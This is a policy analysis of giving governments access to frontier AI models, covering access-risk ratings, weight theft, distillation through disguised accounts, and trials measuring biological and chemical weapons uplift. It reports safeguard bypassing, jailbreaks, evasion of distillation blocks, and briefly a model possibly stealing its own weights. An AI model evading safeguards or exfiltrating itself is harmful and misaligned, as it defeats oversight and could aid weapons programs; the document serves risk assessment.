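Model weights lose value as they age. A government that holds them gets no newer version unless the developer supplies one, and it needs enough advanced chips to run the model it has. A developer that regrets the transfer can refuse to supply updates and wait for the model to become outdated, which is slow but may be the only remedy left.

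### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for RUSI, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They use three levels of access that other researchers had proposed:

- With black-box access, a tester sends requests and sees the answers, with only basic documentation.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. The tester may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples.
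- White-box access opens everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's own safety findings.

These levels describe how far someone can see into a model or change it. They are a poor guide to which safeguards apply. For example, an official using Mythos and an official using Fable would both have roughly black-box access, although one could get far more help with an intrusion.

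The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm meaningfully easier to cause, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings below are those most relevant to whether a developer can keep control.

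| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

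Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access overall. But they find some risk in every type, since even a user who can only send requests may jailbreak the model or copy some of its abilities. They describe access to the infrastructure as the hardest to detect and revoke, which is a reason against installing a model in a government's data centre if the developer expects to want it back.

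Hurel and colleagues wrote the matrix for evaluation companies and independent researchers, so a developer should be careful about applying these ratings to a government. They expressly exclude government regulators and law enforcement and do not discuss states as customers. They also call the ratings indicative and open to revision.

An evaluator works under a contract, for a limited time, on a defined test, and the developer can insist on screening its staff. A government customer usually wants to keep using the model and may refuse to let a foreign company vet its officials. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups among the main threats in almost every category because they worry that such a group might obtain an evaluator's access, but a state customer has access from the start. Their matrix is still a useful list of what can go wrong, but its ratings probably understate the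 danger from a recipient that intends to misuse the model.

### Theft of the weights

A government may steal a model's weights even if the developer never shares them with any government. Anthropic's earlier safety policy addressed this risk through "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic says that a model that crossed a capability threshold triggered stricter protection against misuse and theft. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the earlier policy, describes the third level, ASL-3, as protection against theft by non-state adversaries.

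In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a new footnote excluded all insiders who were either state-compromised or sophisticated. The standard therefore did not require Anthropic to stop an employee whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited or blackmailed. Anthropic could still try to do so, and its October 2024 plans included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

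That footnote is no longer current. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the current policy. The company's notes on versions 3.0 to 3.3 include no new promise to stop insiders working for a state. One reason for the rewrite was doubt that a single company could meet the highest security levels without government help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models, so that part of the report may be about theft by the model itself.

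When a government requests access, the weak point in security may be on the government's side. If a developer installs a model in an ally's data centre, anyone trying to steal it has a reason to recruit the ally's technicians, who are not bound by the developer's security policy. The risk of theft could therefore differ considerably between two friendly governments with the same form of access, depending on who guards the machines.

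### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on them. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so distillation works even with the most restricted form of access.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can take little data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this and several similar projects. It also notes that distillation is legal and common in many countries, but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for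 computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use when the purpose is to build a competitor.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models and that Z.AI took billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The companies allegedly used fake accounts and resellers that hide where a request comes from, and switched automatically to another route when an American developer blocked one. The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying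 that Beijing directed it.

China rejected the charge. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that the agencies published no evidence.

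Outsiders can't check the accusations, because the American developers hold the account records. But the Chinese replies mostly defend distillation in general, which the agencies accept as a legitimate technique, and barely address disguised accounts. According to a US official, Chinese regulators said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment.

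Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Both accounts could be right if distillation helped some companies more than others.

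A government account could be a convenient source of material for distillation. A large ministry sends many varied requests for ordinary reasons, and it could save the answers and give them to a national AI company. Anthropic's distillation classifier might catch a crude attempt, but it would be less likely to catch a few thousand well-chosen questions spread over a year.

The agencies also suggest that developers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. That would be a bad idea for a defensive account. A cybersecurity agency that unknowingly received worse answers could miss a flaw in a hospital's network, and any government that heard of the practice would have reason to doubt every answer it had received.

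### Whether open models make withholding pointless

All these precautions depend on a government being unable to get an equally good model elsewhere. Critics of tight control point to open models, and some recent evidence supports them. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek, in its V4 technical report, estimated that the model trailed the frontier by "approximately three to six months". ENISA waited about three months for Mythos 5, so at the lower estimate an open model could have caught up before the agency began testing. Chinese open models are also popular outside China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on them. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, showing that Chinese models were used more than American ones every week for nineteen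 weeks in a row.

None of this measures the abilities that make Mythos risky. DeepSeek's figure is the company's own estimate of overall performance, and V4 handles only text. Usage on OpenRouter partly reflects price, since a cheap, adequate model will attract a lot of traffic. A model could be three months behind at ordinary programming and much further behind at breaking into a well-defended network, or the other way round. A developer needs a comparison on the dangerous task to rely on the open-weight argument or reject it.

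The gap may also change. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He may be right if distillation is the main cause of China's progress, but if engineering matters as much, the gap could stay small even if American companies block distillation. Computing power is another uncertainty, since DeepSeek delayed V4 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and the United States said in November that it would tighten chip exports again.

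By the time a downloadable model matches Mythos 5, Anthropic will probably have a stronger one, and governments will be asking for that instead.

The case for giving a government a model's weights is strongest for older models. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, handing over the weights adds little danger, and the government gains a system that nobody else can switch off. Handing over the newest model's weights would give the government a lead over its rivals that the developer could not take back, so hosted access is much safer, even if that lead would last only until the next open release.

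## How help to a state program differs from help to an individual

The danger of giving a recipient any form of access to a model depends partly on what the recipient could do without it. Suppose a model can explain why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. A biology graduate working alone may have nobody to ask, so whether the work continues could depend on the explanation. A government laboratory probably employs someone who has seen the same failure before, so the explanation might save its staff an afternoon of work.

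A state program is a government's organised effort to build weapons or run cyber operations, with staff, money, facilities and legal cover. Most individuals have none of these. A program therefore needs less help, but it can also do more with the help it gets. It can start testing a good weapon design the next day, while a graduate without a laboratory gains very little from the same design. So a developer can't assume that a well-equipped recipient gains less.

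### Diffusion and amplification

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) distinguishes diffusion, where AI lets more people do what specialists can already do, from amplification, where AI raises the limit of what specialists can do. The report came out of a June 2025 meeting in Washington, where more than fifty experts discussed AI and biological weapons.

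The participants linked diffusion mainly to general-purpose language models, which can explain a subject and help with troubleshooting. They linked amplification mainly to biological design tools, specialised AI systems that help researchers choose designs and prioritise experiments. They noted that users increasingly chain such tools together. A frontier model that operates a design tool for its user could add to both dangers, so its developer has to consider amplification too.

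Helping an individual mostly poses a diffusion risk, while helping an established state program mostly poses an amplification risk. Helping a government start its first program also poses a diffusion risk, because that government needs to learn what others already know.

Some defences work against individuals but not against state programs. The Federation of American Scientists recommends several layers, including safeguards on models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks, and medical preparedness. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can turn away a suspicious private customer, but a government may own the supplier, or can order a domestic company to cooperate. Detection and preparedness help no matter who caused the outbreak.

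The participants also found it hard to say how much uplift AI gives anyone. Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily write down. A convincing answer from a model may not lead to a working experiment. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. One participant pointed out that research guiding policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

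Measuring a state's baseline is harder still. Researchers can recruit students and compare those who have a model with those who don't, but they can't recruit a rival government's weapons scientists. They have to rely on intelligence reports, which may be old or wrong, or on stand-ins such as scientists from their own country's laboratories.

### How the number of people and their ability combine

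Very few people want to start an epidemic, so the danger from diffusion depends largely on how many people are able to. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates this for one narrow case, in which a lone person or a very small group engineers a virus.

The model is a chain of six estimates:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
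- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of people who would then die

Righetti combines separate estimates for biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. At present, about 89,000 people could engineer such a virus, and the chance of an epidemic from a lone attack is about 0.15% a year. Righetti supposes that an AI system enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make the virus and also helps with planning. The number of capable people rises to about 981,000 and the yearly chance to about 1%. Expected deaths, averaged over all years, including those without an epidemic, rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

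The number of capable people grows elevenfold in this scenario, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold. This is partly because most of the newcomers have less training, and Righetti judges such people less likely to try.

All these figures rest heavily on judgement. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI is 0.15% to 13%, and none of the AI figures allow for new safeguards. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed the model and gave a somewhat lower median of 0.6% a year. The model is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for predicting deaths.

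In a scenario closer to amplification, AI would also help attackers identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic, and Righetti's estimate of expected deaths would rise from 14,000 a year to 50,000. Better weapons could therefore add more expected harm than additional attackers would, even if the attackers were still amateurs.

Righetti leaves out misuse by states, which needs its own analysis because the figures for individuals don't carry over. There are fewer than two hundred governments, compared with millions of graduates. A much larger share of governments could build a weapon, and their own police won't stop them. The estimate of how many would try changes most. For individuals, it is a tiny rate applied to a huge population, but whether a state tries depends on a few leaders, and that decision may change after a coup or a lost war.

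A developer considering a request from one named government needs to judge what that government wants, what the model would add, and how much harm could follow. It can do this without knowing how many governments there are.

### Whether a government is a more dangerous recipient

Governments have wanted biological weapons even though a contagious disease could kill their own citizens. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and afterwards secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. This history weakens the usual argument for trusting governments more than anonymous users, which begins with intent. According to that argument, a few among hundreds of millions of users may want to kill as many people as possible, while leaders normally want to stay in power.

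Governments are also easier to deter, because they have cities, armed forces and an economy that others can attack or sanction. A lone attacker who expects to die has much less to lose. But deterrence depends on working out who was responsible, and a government may hope that others will mistake an attack for a natural outbreak. Identifying the attacker can be slow even within one country. The FBI took almost seven years to name the person it held responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

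The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, an individual used the skills and materials of a state program for a private crime. A developer that gives a government laboratory a model with relaxed safeguards also gives it to every scientist there with a login, and the government's good intentions don't guarantee that all of them will use it responsibly.

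The main reason to fear states more than individuals is the scale of harm they can do. A state can produce weapons in quantity and deliver them with aircraft and missiles. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, yet its biological attacks are not known to have hurt anyone. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The gap between the harm states and small groups can do is narrower for contagious diseases, because an epidemic spreads on its own. It is widest for nuclear weapons, because no individual can enrich uranium at home.

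Unlike individuals, states have also signed treaties against such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapon, and a government that breaks them risks sanctions and lost allies. The biological convention also forbids its parties to help any state acquire biological weapons, which gives a developer's home government a legal reason to stop a dangerous transfer. But it permits research for protection against disease and attack, so a government laboratory can have a lawful reason to ask about dangerous pathogens. Unlike the chemical convention, it has no inspectors who could check what the research is for.

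A lone attacker stays hidden by being small and ordinary, while a government can hide a weapons program by classifying the work, lying about it and punishing staff who talk. After anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. Iraq hid its biological weapons for four years after the 1991 Gulf War from United Nations inspectors who were working inside the country.

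Large programs are still hard to hide completely because they need so many people. A defector told Britain about much of the Soviet program in 1989. If a model could do the work of some specialists, a government would need to recruit fewer people, which would leave fewer who might defect and less for foreign intelligence services to notice. A test of scientific ability would miss this kind of help, because the program might produce the same weapon with a smaller staff.

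### Whether capable states gain little

One argument for giving governments access is that states can already build terrible weapons, so a model adds little. How true this is depends on the state.

The argument that a model adds little to a state program holds best for an advanced program that wants help with weapons it already has. A government that has built nuclear warheads for decades learns nothing from a model's account of how they work. It may also have capable AI models of its own, which further increase what it can do without the new model.

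The argument is much weaker when an advanced program wants something new. Its scientists work near the limit of what anyone knows, where amplification matters most. They can recognise a good suggestion among many poor ones and have the equipment to test it. A model that shortened their work by a year might also matter a great deal to a rival that needed that year to prepare a defence. Whether current models can help such scientists that much needs to be tested. The experts in Washington warned against assuming either that impressive answers lead to real weapons or that today's obstacles will last.

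A moderately resourced state program may gain the most from a model's help. It has laboratories, money and competent staff but lacks a few people with rare experience, so it can use good advice but can't easily get it elsewhere. Iraq was roughly in this position in the 1980s. By early 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but it had not mastered every part of the work. A model that supplied the missing expertise could have removed some of the remaining obstacles.

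A new program has the most to learn, and a model could help it train staff, plan the work and avoid early mistakes. But the program still has to build laboratories and give people practical experience, which may take years. By then other models may offer the same help, and other governments may have noticed the construction. For nuclear weapons, it must also get plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no model can provide. Biological work depends less on rare items, since much of the equipment is dual-use and ordinary laboratories already have it.

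Access to a model might also influence whether a government starts a new program. A government that had judged a weapon too slow or expensive to develop might reconsider if a model made the work look faster or cheaper. The model would then have changed the government's intent as well as its ability, and a comparison of scientists with and without the model would not detect the change in intent.

### How Anthropic's threshold for states changed

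Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had separate weapons thresholds for individuals and states. The lower threshold dealt with diffusion. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The higher threshold, which Anthropic added in version 2.1 in March 2025, dealt mostly with amplification and concerned substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)".

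The difference also affected how Anthropic thought about theft. The company stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to cover employees working for a foreign state. It reasoned that the lower threshold was about many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a stolen copy. This reasoning makes sense for amateurs, but a state program needs only one stolen copy. Anthropic expected the higher threshold to require a stronger standard, ASL-4, and promised to publish more details later.

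Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) replaced state programs with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which it gave only as an example of a possible threat. Version 3.3 changed the threshold again in May. The current version, 3.4, does not mention this threshold in its list of changes.

| Versions | Who gets the help | What help counts | Which weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
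| 2.1 and 2.2 (March to May 2025) | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Substantial uplift, for example new designs, much faster work or far lower technical barriers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| 3.0 to 3.2 (February to April 2026) | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Chemical and biological, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
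| 3.3 and 3.4 (May to July 2026) | A well-resourced team | Replacing rare expertise in designing and using a new weapon | Chemical and biological, with potential consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a test of whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons of this kind. A model meets the test if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a weapon without "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Footnotes specify that the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities, and that the "small number" of specialists might be a few hundred. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

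Neither of the current weapons thresholds mentions state programs. States come up under a separate threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic recommends that the developer show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", have become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This threshold covers weapons development among other fields, but Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research.

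The threshold still covers states without the word "state", because a small government program could easily have a few million dollars and some recent graduates. It also covers a rich terrorist group with the same resources, which the 2025 wording would have missed. A threshold based on resources is also easier to test, because the developer doesn't need to know who employs the team. Anthropic explained the May change only as a way "to better track the threat model of concern".

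The new wording covers less in other ways. The 2025 threshold counted help that greatly accelerated existing work, so it could apply to a program that already had the specialists it needed. The current threshold depends on whether the model can replace such specialists. An advanced program that already employs several of them could work much faster with the model, but that speedup would not show that the threshold had been crossed.

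A moderately resourced state that wanted a known weapon also wouldn't clearly fit either threshold, because the one for known weapons is about people with basic training and the one for new weapons is about well-resourced teams. Neither threshold covers radiological or nuclear weapons any longer. Anthropic's usage policy would also apply to a government seeking help with a nuclear weapon, but the request would no longer trigger a threshold written for such weapons.

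Crossing the threshold also has different consequences now. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to put the required safeguards in place. It now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers about them. It recommends a tougher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

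Both standards are mainly about people who get around the safeguards or steal the model. A government with an approved account may not need to do either, because the developer may have agreed to lift some safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, so the officer should review a large agreement with a government. The policy does not give the officer a separate test for state customers.

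### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure

The biological and chemical thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separate novices from experts but do not name state programs. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives meaningful help to a novice making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI describes the resulting danger as more frequent attacks by "non-state actors". A model reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the whole process of making a known or new biological threat without human intervention.

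The expert could work for a government, so the Critical level would cover some help to a state program. As with Anthropic's current policy, the levels would not cover helping an experienced team make a known weapon faster, because the team's members are not novices and the weapon is not new.

OpenAI also requires a danger to be "net new" before tracking it closely. A harm counts as new if the tools of about 2021 would not have allowed it at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same kind of attacker. A weapon that some states already have could therefore be new for a government that has never had it.

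OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate research category, where it is still working out how to assess the danger. The criterion for nuclear weapons in its framework is whether a model could enable or greatly accelerate their development while the user remains undetected. This is close to the problem of a secret state program, although OpenAI does not name one. If a model could do this, OpenAI would consult the US government as it strengthened its safeguards, partly because much of the relevant information is classified.

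The framework is from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using it in September 2026, when its *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as the first OpenAI model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The framework is likely to be revised, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would develop it further to reflect what future models can do and where they operate.

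Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels for models. A Google DeepMind post (2025, updated April 2026) describes adding "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to its existing critical levels.

OpenAI and Anthropic measure uplift from a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares a novice who has its model with one who has the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new weapons. A fixed baseline is cautious because a model can still cross the threshold after competitors have released something just as capable. It also prevents a company from excusing each new model by arguing that the last one was nearly as dangerous.

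A decision about one government also needs a current baseline, which includes any open model that the government can already download.

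## Testing for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Developers cannot test their models in a real weapons program to see how much they would help, so they and outside researchers use substitutes: exam questions, ratings by specialists, written plans and practice laboratory work. The results can look contradictory. In two trials published in February 2026, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on computer-based biology problems, but were no more likely to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks.

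### Four kinds of test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts misuse tests into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Uplift trials on paper and in a laboratory are best treated separately because they measure very different things, so there are four kinds of test in all.

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical laboratory problems. Specialists average about 0.22 on the version Anthropic uses, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scores 0.58. Researchers can cheaply rerun benchmarks on every new model. A high score alone is weak evidence of uplift, but a low score is more informative because a model that fails basic questions probably can't help much. Frontier models no longer get low scores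 on most of these tests, so developers have largely lost this reassurance.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it was. Anthropic's experts rate uplift from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few people in the world could offer. A 2 means the model would save an expert meaningful time. Specialists can spot errors that an exam would miss, but their ratings are opinions and can differ widely. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a 3, and another gave it a 0.

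A planning trial with a control group measures uplift more directly. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, and ask everyone to write a plan. Graders then compare the plans. The trial shows whether the model improves plans, but not whether anyone could carry them out.

Laboratory trials make the same comparison with real equipment. They come closest to real work, but they are slow and expensive, and researchers have usually moved on to newer models by the time the results appear.

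### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods.

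The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

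Because so few participants in this trial finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this type, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People usually quote the 1.42 estimate, but it is not the trial's main result.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at such a task with only the internet. The best estimate is that about 28 would succeed with a language model, but the interval runs from about 15 to about 52. The trial does not establish whether models helped, because the interval includes both no difference (a ratio of 1) and a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. Their analysis makes an effect much larger than 2.6-fold unlikely for people like these using the models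 of mid-2025.

The main result is even less precise. If two more people in the group with models had finished the core tasks, that group would have been ahead. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. The trial is therefore far too small to support a headline that AI "did not help".

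The participants' own accounts are consistent with the models having a modest effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with access to models found them less helpful by the end than in the second week. The models often gave them wrong answers, which are hard for novices to notice.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

The effect was much larger when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks that took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is far above 1, which is strong evidence that the models helped with these tasks.

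A ratio of accuracies is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy. A rise from 5% to 21% correct is about 4.16-fold, and so is a rise from 20% to 83%, but a person who is right 83% of the time is far more useful to work with than one who is right 21% of the time. The participants also knew whether they had access to a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts working without AI on four of the benchmarks, and novices using models beat the experts on three. The experts did not work under their normal conditions, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask colleagues. Surprisingly, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices evidently did not use the models to their full ability, and more skilled users might have gained more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little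 difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares these two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is the most natural reading, because laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge.

### Planning trials with trained biologists

The first planning trials found little evidence that language models help people plan attacks. The think tank RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without the language models of summer 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the difference in how workable the two groups' plans were had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64%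 of the time.

Such trials remained rare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with reporting one, although OpenAI had published a trial of GPT-4 in 2024. Each group in Anthropic's trial had 8 to 10 people.

Anthropic ran a more demanding trial for Claude Mythos Preview and described it in the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no expertise in biological weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult, published virology task. Anthropic lists 28 participants: six with only the internet, ten with the older model Opus 4.6 and twelve with Mythos Preview. The trial is sometimes said to have had 33 participants, but that figure includes five procedures that Mythos Preview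 wrote by itself.

Graders marked each procedure out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the group with only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete procedure.

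The average scores usually quoted for the trial are 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. The system card's text focuses on critical failures rather than average scores, and *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives a control score of 0.27. The lower score may come from the control group in an earlier trial of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic included for comparison.

If the scores of 0.64 and 0.37 are correct, the biologists with the model scored about 1.7 times as high as those without it. That does not make them 1.7 times as capable of producing a weapon. They earned points for parts of a written procedure, and one critical failure stops the whole procedure from working, so a biologist could go from 37% to 64% and still have a procedure that fails.

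The ratio can also make progress look too small. Suppose, unrealistically, that a biologist has the same independent chance of avoiding each of the 18 critical failures:

| Average critical failures | Chance of avoiding each one | Chance of avoiding all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (with Opus 4.6) | 63% | About 0.03% |
| 4.3 (with Mythos Preview) | 76% | About 0.7% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's mark for a notable result) | 90% | About 15% |

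On these assumptions, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview raises the chance of a sound procedure more than twentyfold, but leaves it below 1%. A further improvement of about the same size raises it to 15%. Someone who followed only the average score would see steady progress and could miss the point at which plans started to work. Even a sound procedure must still be carried out, and Anthropic notes that this work remains difficult for experts.

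The control group also had only six people, so one unusually good or bad biologist could have shifted its average noticeably.

### Results for newer models

Anthropic has since tested small teams, which are closer to how a real weapons program works. The table covers its recent exercises except the virology trial.

| Model | Participants and task | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Ten PhD-level biologists planning a catastrophic scenario | Results from earlier models | No plan that graders judged both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed |
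| Mythos 5 | Five three-person teams on a similar task, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled model user | No control group reported | Teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Mythos 5 | Ten chemists with PhDs, working alone | Seven with the model, three with only the internet | Significant uplift, mostly moderate, with practical obstacles unsolved |
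| Mythos 5 | Six biologists, each paired with a skilled model user, planning a defence against a crop disease | Three specialist pairs and three generalist pairs, all with the model | Two generalist pairs beat every specialist pair |
| Mythos 5.1 | Five such pairs on the same kind of defensive task | Two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs, all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart |

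The crop disease exercise gave Anthropic its strongest sign that Mythos 5 might replace rare expertise. Pairs using the model took 16 hours to write plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But no pair worked without the model, so the exercise didn't measure how much time it saved or how far the generalists would have trailed the specialists without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists regained a small lead. With five or six pairs each time, the change could easily be chance.

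Mythos 5 came close to Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons but, the company concluded, did not cross it, because the model was weak at producing original ideas and recovering from serious errors. Anthropic also judged that the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. Fable 5's classifiers therefore also restrict advanced biological research.

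Mythos 5.1 brought only modest gains. Biology experts gave it a median uplift rating of 2, the same as Mythos Preview. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. None of Anthropic's experts has given any model a 4.

OpenAI's latest results also point to gradual change. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability. SecureBio also found that an early version without OpenAI's separate biological classifiers rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. OpenAI rates the model High, but not Critical, for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement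 Tier* (2026).

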